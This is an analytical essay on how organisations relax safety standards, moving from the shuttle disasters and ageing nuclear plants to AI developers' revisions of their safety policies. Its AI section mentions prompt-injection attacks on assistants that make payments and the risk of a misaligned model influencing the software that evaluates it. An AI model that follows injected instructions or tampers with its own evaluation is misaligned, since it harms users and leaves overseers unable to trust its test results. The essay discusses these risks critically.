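Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle in much the same way. The shuttle's large fuel tank was coated with foam to stop ice forming on it. NASA originally required that the critical part of the tank shed no debris, because the orbiter's heat-shielding tiles were extremely fragile. They only had to withstand a blow of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height.

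The tank never met this requirement. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reports foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp where the orbiter was attached to the tank. This ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten.

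The Board traced how NASA came to treat this danger as a maintenance matter. Every damaged orbiter landed safely until 2003, and technicians repaired the tiles before the next flight. In 1983, when the ramp first lost a large piece, NASA closed its report on the problem because it had repaired the orbiter, though it had not dealt with the foam. By 1990 its staff were describing foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, one that affected the time needed to prepare for the next launch. NASA also began to label them "in-family", a category for problems it had seen before and believed it understood. Under its rules, even a result outside the permitted limits could count as in-family if the shuttle programme approved it.

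In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long hit one of a space shuttle's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an anomaly, which engineers would have had to resolve or prove harmless before the next flight. Managers asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights. In a slide justifying the first of those flights, NASA noted that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage "in 112 flights". NASA was also in a hurry to finish part of the International Space Station, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. On the second flight, in January 2003, foam from the same part of the fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing. The orbiter broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

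After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, redesigned the joint and created a new safety office. But the safety staff at its space centres were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. This is good evidence that replacing the people who made a mistake isn't enough to prevent the next one, and that an organisation can go through a disaster and still not recognise the same pattern in a different component.

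It is weaker evidence about organisations in general, because both accidents happened at one agency, with similar budget problems and much the same culture. The Board's agreement with Vaughan isn't an independent check on her theory either, since she worked for the Board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she mentions in *NASA Revisited*.

### What a run of safe flights can show

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Suppose each flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and the flights are independent. The chance that n flights in a row all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5%:

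(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Uneventful uses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 112 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The figure for three uses comes from the exact equation because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small. From 24 safe flights alone, NASA could not rule out a failure rate of about 12%, or one flight in eight. The true rate was probably much lower.

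*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, recounts Feynman's report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but still had a 79% chance if the engineers were right. The perfect record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1, even though the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

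People can also easily misjudge a risk by counting flights that didn't test it. NASA's slide cited 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam, but on most of them the ramp was not known to have lost any. The slide listed three earlier flights on which it had. All three survived, but that is compatible with large pieces of ramp foam doing fatal damage up to 63% of the times they come off. Similarly, no earlier shuttle had flown with its joints anywhere near as cold as Challenger's, so the 24 earlier flights showed very little about a launch at 31°F.

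### Ageing nuclear plants

Shuttle managers were wrong to accept the damage, but people can also relax a limit because they have learned it was too strict. In June 2011 the Associated Press reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had repeatedly eased its limits when ageing power plants had trouble meeting them. The NRC allowed some valves to leak up to 20 times as much as before. When cracks spread through the tubes in plants' steam generators, it accepted an easier test for the tubes. It also twice relaxed a limit on how brittle a reactor's steel vessel could become.

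The NRC and the industry answered that the engineers who set the original limits had known less and so had left very large margins. Decades of research, they said, had since shown that some of those margins were unnecessary.

Limits would loosen as plants age under either account, so the loosening doesn't show which one is right. The timing of the research doesn't either, because a regulator has little reason to study a limit that every plant meets easily, and even honest research will often begin when plants get close to failing it. It would be more useful to know whether the NRC's evidence was independent of the plants' need for relief, and whether its new predictions have held up.

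The evidence is fairly good for the reactor vessels. Radiation slowly makes their steel brittle, and a sudden flood of cold water in an emergency could then crack it. Engineers track this with a "reference temperature", which rises as the steel becomes more brittle. The Associated Press calculated that the NRC had raised the limit first by 50% and then to 78% above the original, but a percentage change in a Fahrenheit temperature doesn't measure the change in risk. Before the second increase, made in 2010, researchers cut up steel from vessels that had seen little or no use and found that its flaws were mostly smaller and less dangerous than assumed under the old rule. Although the NRC loosened the temperature limit, it tightened its goal for risk, lowering the acceptable yearly chance of a crack through the vessel wall from five in a million to one in a million.

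This is a reply to the charge of simple backsliding, but it doesn't prove that the new limit is safe. The one-in-a-million figure comes from computer models, the industry took part in the research, and the operating record is too short to confirm the figure. By 2011 American reactors had run for more than 3,000 years in total without a burst vessel. By the rule of three, that only shows that each reactor's yearly risk is below about one in 1,000, and the NRC's target is 1,000 times lower.

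The valves and tubes need separate evidence. Plants can remove some cracked tubes, measure the pressure at which they burst, and compare it with the easier test's prediction. Engineers can calculate how much radiation the valves' extra leakage would release in an accident and check the calculation against measured leaks. The Associated Press's account would look stronger if tubes burst at lower pressures than predicted, or if each new limit were just loose enough for the worst plant to pass. The NRC's account would look stronger if its research had also led it to tighten some limits, including ones that plants would then struggle to meet.

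### Normal failures in AI

Johann Rehberger, an AI security researcher, argues that companies are coming to treat unsafe uses of language models as normal (quoted in Willison 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). The models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker uses prompt injection, yet companies let them take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax and may stop having people check the models' work. Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

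The rule of three supports his reasoning. Suppose an AI assistant handles 10,000 emails without losing any money. That looks like a failure rate below 0.03%. But if only five of the emails contained an attack, attacks could still succeed up to 45% of the time. The record is an even weaker guide to next year, because criminals can adapt, as NASA's O-rings could not, and will try harder once more companies let assistants make payments.

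NASA's shuttle design allowed for no erosion, whereas AI developers openly expect some attacks to succeed and often publish the rate. Using a system with a known fault isn't normalization of deviance if somebody has set a limit on the harm and sticks to it. It becomes normalization of deviance when people raise the limit to fit the results, as NASA did when it accepted more erosion because it had seen more. Rehberger describes companies lowering their guard in this way, but the passage Willison quotes doesn't measure how many have done so. OpenAI, by contrast, paused some training and expanded its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face.

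The forum post on Apollo applies the idea to safety tests. It reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to help fix the software used to evaluate that same model, and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own test. The post compares this to O-ring erosion, a known problem that an organisation decides to tolerate. A single disclosed case is closer to the start of that process than to its end. The comparison would be much stronger if later models did more of this work while Anthropic checked it less.

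Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a different way for standards to slip, which they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering but given them weaker meanings. They are mainly concerned with military use, where an official who sees the familiar terms may approve a system in the belief that it has passed the usual checks.

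One of Khlaaf and West's examples is the "safety case". In older industries, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk comes first, and the safety case has to show the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set that level. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, but AI companies use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

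Khlaaf and West also object to who chooses the acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk, thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. No public body has agreed on a comparable figure for AI, so Khlaaf and West argue that companies are in effect choosing one themselves.

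Khlaaf and West's point about safety cases is serious, because a developer that sets the target while arguing that its model is safe can choose a target the model will meet. But a word can change its meaning in a new field without making anyone less safe. Probing a model for harmful answers is useful whatever people call it. Khlaaf and West show that the definitions differ, but not that a company released a system the older methods would have stopped. Their account also differs from Vaughan's because NASA drifted away from a clear standard, whereas AI never had an agreed limit on risk.

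### The problem of hindsight

One objection to all these comparisons with the shuttle is that people remember the relaxations that ended badly. Suppose a space programme accepts 200 small departures from its specifications, and two eventually cause a disaster. Investigators will study those two and find a series of memos in which engineers accepted a little more damage each time. If there are similar memos for the other 198, the pattern is a poor way to tell which departures are deadly. The Columbia Board made a related criticism of Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. It pointed out that a player knows the next shot may kill, but NASA's staff didn't see their decisions that way at the time.

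It's true, as in the objection, that gradual acceptance doesn't prove a disaster is coming. But in this example it would still mean a 1% chance of one, which is enough to justify a test or a short delay. Some of the shuttle evidence also doesn't depend on hindsight. Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before Challenger's last flight, and the O-ring had already lost nearly twice the "maximum" that NASA had calculated. In 1990, 13 years before Columbia's last flight, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk.

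Nobody yet knows how the AI cases will end, so people can't judge them by the outcome. They can look for the kind of evidence NASA had before its accidents, such as burned O-rings on shuttles that landed safely. Near misses like these are more informative than a clean record. If a developer predicts that attackers will succeed at most 1% of the time and they succeed 2% of the time, the prediction was wrong even if nobody lost any money.

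It also helps to compare each result with the original standard instead of the previous result. Suppose a developer's limit on harmful answers is 1%, and it accepts a model that scores 1.5% because the difference is small. It then accepts 2.2% and later 3.3%, each about 50% higher than the last. No single step looks dramatic, but the developer now accepts more than three times as many harmful answers as its standard allows. The same check works for a series of small amendments to a written policy, such as those Anthropic has made, and it is easier when the developer publishes each change with its reasons.

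## Should a developer keep a standard its competitors do not keep?

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes, so the policy is the fullest record of an AI company openly relaxing its own safety standard. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It argued mainly that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, which has little to do with faulty tests or new evidence about harm.

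### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the higher levels to be defined later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

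Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

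The 2023 clause would probably never have applied, but one careless rival was enough to trigger the 2024 clause, so it covered ordinary competition. Anyone who knew only the main promise would have thought Anthropic was more firmly bound than it was.

### Small changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls. It had left basic techniques out of some capability tests, and it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show that a model was a safe distance from the threshold. The original policy required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached the threshold.

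Anthropic then relaxed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates.

A three-day delay doesn't by itself justify three extra months between tests. Anthropic argued that the short deadline made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. The missing techniques give that some support, because people tend to leave such things out when they hurry. But a model could now improve for twice as long between full tests, and Anthropic could have kept a quick check at three months alongside a thorough one at six. The company also said nobody could yet predict the buffer with confidence, which is a fair reason to stop claiming a precise margin but would also have been a reason to choose a larger one.

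That revision loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

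In between, Anthropic added the footnote that excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons in the changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model. This argument is about how harm happens, so it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic could meet the old requirement. But it has a gap, because one employee who stole the weights and put them online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

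There is an argument for each of these changes. Their combined effect since the 2023 policy is less frequent testing, no fixed safety margin, no duty to plan a level ahead and fewer kinds of thieves to guard against.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund's comparison with the old policy gives this picture:

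| | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards; the ladder of ASLs for future models; the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher; radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk category, and references to hacking |
| Turned into advice for the industry | Security against theft by state-level attackers; a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
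| Redefined | One threshold for AI research, set at two years of progress in one; separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections; an officer responsible for the policy; anonymous reporting of breaches; a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months; a public Roadmap of safety goals; sabotage by AI systems as a risk category; commitments that depend on what competitors do |

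Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. What it weakened was its commitment to stronger ones later.

Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold just as it was about to apply, and the change deserves more attention than it got. On 10 February the company was already finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" about the model's risks. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only the higher one from the old policy. Its Risk Reports still cover some of the same ground.

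The company also did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks and hacking. Hacking had been only under "active assessment" and was not a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Whether hacking could cause one was still unsettled six months later, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of its hacking ability.

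### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one didn't produce the agreement about danger it had hoped for. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes SL5, the level of security needed against the world's most capable cyber powers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

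Ambiguity is a good reason to write a clearer threshold, but a weak reason to drop the requirements that apply once a threshold is crossed. RAND's judgement is stronger evidence, but it concerns SL5, and Anthropic moved security at roughly SL4 into its recommendations for industry. To justify that move, the company needs its other argument, that the burden of acting alone would be too great.

Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but wrote that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. The company deserves credit for withdrawing its promise openly instead, which let people debate the decision. With easy definitions, it could have kept the promise word for word and met it every time, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing that anything had changed.

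### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of progress and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

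Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has cut something from the public version of a Risk Report, but it narrows the group of staff who must see the full text from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its web page listing the versions on 2 December.

The threshold for AI research changed again in version 3.4. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. At twice the speed, one year would bring two years of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

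Suppose chip shortages would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the speed of progress, because each year now contains two threefold gains instead of one (3 × 3 = 9), yet the total is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic says this would not count as crossing the threshold, because there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue without speeding up. That's reasonable as long as the shortage lasts, but if it ended suddenly, progress would accelerate without the threshold having given any warning.

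In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The goals aren't binding, and "strive" allows exceptions, but no earlier version of the policy addressed relaxing a standard after failing it so directly.

The early record is good. By April Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the people who had taken part in its public bounty programmes. The goal was to match or beat their results by January 2027, and Anthropic declared it met in October 2026. A goal may be met early because the company worked hard or because the goal was easy. Anthropic had written beforehand that it had only "moderate confidence" of success,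 which counts against the goal having been easy. Still, the rule will not be properly tested until the company misses a goal.

### Did the old promise do more harm than good?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. Crossing a high threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a motive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed it. Williams and Freund report the argument and add that this could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

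He is probably right that people who have to make a subjective call will find reasons for the convenient answer when a product launch depends on it. But drug makers also lose money when they discard a failed batch, and regulators responded by requiring investigations and records, rather than by letting companies sell failed batches to encourage honest reporting. Removing the consequence of a finding makes it easier to report honestly, but the finding then matters less.

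Critics object that people need a promise for the times when it is hard to keep, and a company that can rewrite it at those times hasn't really promised anything. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let its commitment look more binding than it was, and agree that it failed to correct that impression. People also acted on the impression. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He offers this as evidence that good practices spread through competition for staff, but it also means that dropping a practice takes something away from the people who joined because of it.

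Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the rule before reaching the higher levels. The timing counts in its favour, because a developer that changes a rule in advance can't yet know which result the change will excuse. A drug maker can reasonably fix its number of retests before the first test for the same reason. This defence works for the security standards but works badly for the entry-level researcher threshold, where Anthropic already knew the result was close.

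Anthropic gave up an obligation because it expected a situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety and less careful ones overtake it. In version 3.4 it writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It already had an escape clause for that case, which applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but it did not use the clause.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and say why. They prefer the third option because the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company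 decided to go ahead.

Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that a report admitting this would cause far less alarm than a pause. Other companies may copy the retreat without also becoming more open. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to cut from its reports. Williams and Freund worry less than others do about the lost promise to pause, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

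Their three options leave out a narrower promise. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for a fixed period, say three months, after crossing a threshold. That would have limited how far it could fall behind competitors while still raising the alarm, which Williams and Freund think a report can't do.

### Five small risks

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what would exist anyway because of others. Suppose five firms each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does so is

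1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Each of the five firms can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the total risk would only fall from 4.9% to 3.9%. But if all five continue for that reason, the world faces a 4.9% risk that nobody decided to accept.

A company that looked only at its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the total, would also find its own models more acceptable the more dangerous its competitors became. If everyone else's combined risk of causing a catastrophe is R, a company with a 1% risk of its own adds 0.01 × (1 − R). That is a full percentage point if the others pose no risk, but only half a point if their combined risk is 50%.

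Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the five firms $100 billion, and the public far more. For $1 billion, a firm can cut its own risk of causing one from 1% to 0.2%.

| Firms that pay | Total risk | Average saving for each firm that pays | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | – | – |
| One | 4.1% | $0.8 billion | $1 billion |
| All five | 1.0% | $3.9 billion | $1 billion |

A firm loses money on average if it pays alone, and also if it pays after the other four have. Yet all five would be much better off if everyone paid. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to developers who would like to slow down, but not alone.

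Marginal risk is still a sound idea. A firm deciding whether to release a model should ask what would happen if it did not, as the release rule already requires. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the rule allows release only when the chance of that loss is below 1%. If rivals would cause half of the loss anyway, the limit rises to about 2%. But a firm that would add little risk should not conclude that the total risk is acceptable.

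Anthropic's current policy guards against this to some extent. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk competitors have already created. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. These rules require the company to state the total risk, but they don't stop it from adding to that risk.

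The strength of the argument from marginal risk also depends on the kind of harm. The argument is fairly strong if a poisoner can get the same instructions from a rival's unfiltered model, because a filter then stops only people who don't know about the rival or don't bother to switch. It is much weaker for a model that might sabotage its own developer's work, because another company's carelessness doesn't make that model safer.

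### When stopping alone makes things worse

The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that when one firm stops, the others change what they do. Its customers and researchers may move to competitors, which then have more money and talent and perhaps less reason to be careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the company conceded that one firm could pause more easily than several, but said this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

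Whether that makes the world less safe depends on how much the rivals change:

| What happens when one of five firms stops | Risk from each remaining firm | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| (Nobody stops) | 1% | 4.9% |
| Rivals follow its example and take more care | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Rivals carry on as before | 1% | 3.9% |
| Rivals become slightly more dangerous | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| Rivals become much more dangerous | 1.3% | 5.1% |

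In this example, the pause backfires only if each rival's risk rises by more than about a quarter. That could happen, particularly if the firm that stops finds most of the safety techniques the others use. The calculation leaves out the loss of those techniques and any extra time the pause gives governments to act. But a company that uses this argument against pausing should say how much it expects its rivals' risk to rise, and why. Each of the five firms can also believe that it is the careful one and that stopping would leave AI development to less careful rivals, but they can't all be right.

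Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory holds that when a company shows a responsible practice is possible, competition for staff and customers can push its rivals to adopt it. If the effect is as strong as he says, it should weaken the case against acting alone. A leading company's retreat should also make it easier for others to retreat. xAI removed its numerical limits four months after version 3.0, though the timing does not show that one caused the other.

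A developer can at least slow down alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of the model's main training from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, and that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Accounts differ on what stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models, which would still allow a company to train and use them internally.

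Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that safety is profitable, but it counts against the assumption that investors will always punish a delay.

The delay is also some evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never pause after dropping its promise to do so. But it was the kind of pause the company prefers. Amodei called it proactive, no threshold required it, and Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it has done enough. He still rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

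Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model in this way. The gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much Anthropic thinks it can do alone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can specify in its standard when competitors' actions would justify relaxing it. OpenAI did so in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards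 stronger than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has met it. The condition about overall risk is a marginal risk test, so it has the same problems as in the case of the five firms. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival prevents a race below the level of the worst developer, but still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still satisfy that condition.

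In version 3.0 Anthropic reversed this arrangement. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started from strong safeguards that the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. The two policies look logically similar but can produce opposite results. Two firms might each be happy to have strong safeguards if the other did. They will both keep strong safeguards if they start with them and relax only when the other fails to match them. But if both start with weak safeguards and wait for the other to improve, neither will improve, and neither will have broken a promise.

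The terms of version 3.4 make it fairly unlikely that the strong commitments will apply. These commitments concern models that have crossed the threshold for AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will also delay as needed to match their safety. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument.

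Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some developer is careless. In other cases like this, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also makes a more modest promise, which could apply at any time, to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. This raises standards without requiring all developers to act together, and other companies could easily adopt the same rule.

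### Shared limits

If developers are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that binds all of them is the obvious way out. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause. It wanted several well-resourced developers to take part, with rules for what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

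By November OpenAI was proposing limits of its own. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree not to exceed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. (Perplexity in the textbook sense can't go below 1, so these figures are presumably on a logarithmic scale.)

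On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, a post signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, describes how this would work. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model. The summary also notes that the company hasn't said where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

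Without those two things, the proposal isn't yet a standard that anyone could fail. Developers can measure perplexity early in training, which is an advantage, but scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and none of it has leaked into the training data. Developers also add much of a model's skill later, through reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity can differ widely in what they can do. If perplexity became the limit, developers would have a strong incentive to put their effort into the later stages, and Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect the skills added there.

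Developers could also cheat on an agreement. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. An agreement therefore needs inspectors, and probably a government to back them. Williams and Freund argued in March that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the collective problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly meets that demand by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI may improve AI.

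A developer that says it would keep a strict standard if its competitors did can show that it is serious without waiting for a law. Anthropic or OpenAI, for example, could publish a specific limit now, name the competitors whose agreement it needs, and promise to stop at that limit if they all sign and accept inspection. The promise would barely restrict the developer until the others joined, and it would give them a definite proposal to accept or refuse.

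## Who may change a standard, and on what terms?

A developer can have a sound reason for loosening its own standard and still fail to convince outsiders. Suppose it raises its limit on harmful answers from 1% to 3%, and outsiders think that about 30% of such limits are stricter than they need to be. If the developer would have raised the limit whether or not it was too strict, outsiders should remain 30% confident that it was. Suppose instead that an independent board makes the change, and that the board loosens 90% of the limits that are too strict but only 10% of those that aren't. Outsiders should then be about 79% confident that the old limit was too strict.

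The developer can publish its evidence, which helps, but it also chose which studies to run and which results to release. A developer with good reasons for changing a standard can therefore benefit from giving up part of its control over revisions.

### Binding yourself in advance

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied how people protect a decision from their own later wishes. His main example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Elster calls this precommitment. By his definition, the earlier decision must start a process in the outside world that makes it harder to act on a change of mind, so a firm resolution alone doesn't count.

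By that test, a safety framework that its author can rewrite at any time is a weak precommitment. The only deterrent is the embarrassment of rewriting it, which didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. Elster himself later doubted that political bodies really bind themselves, and argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions more often bind others. Similarly, a company's safety team that writes a framework is mostly binding colleagues who will later want to release a model, so it matters whether those colleagues can change it.

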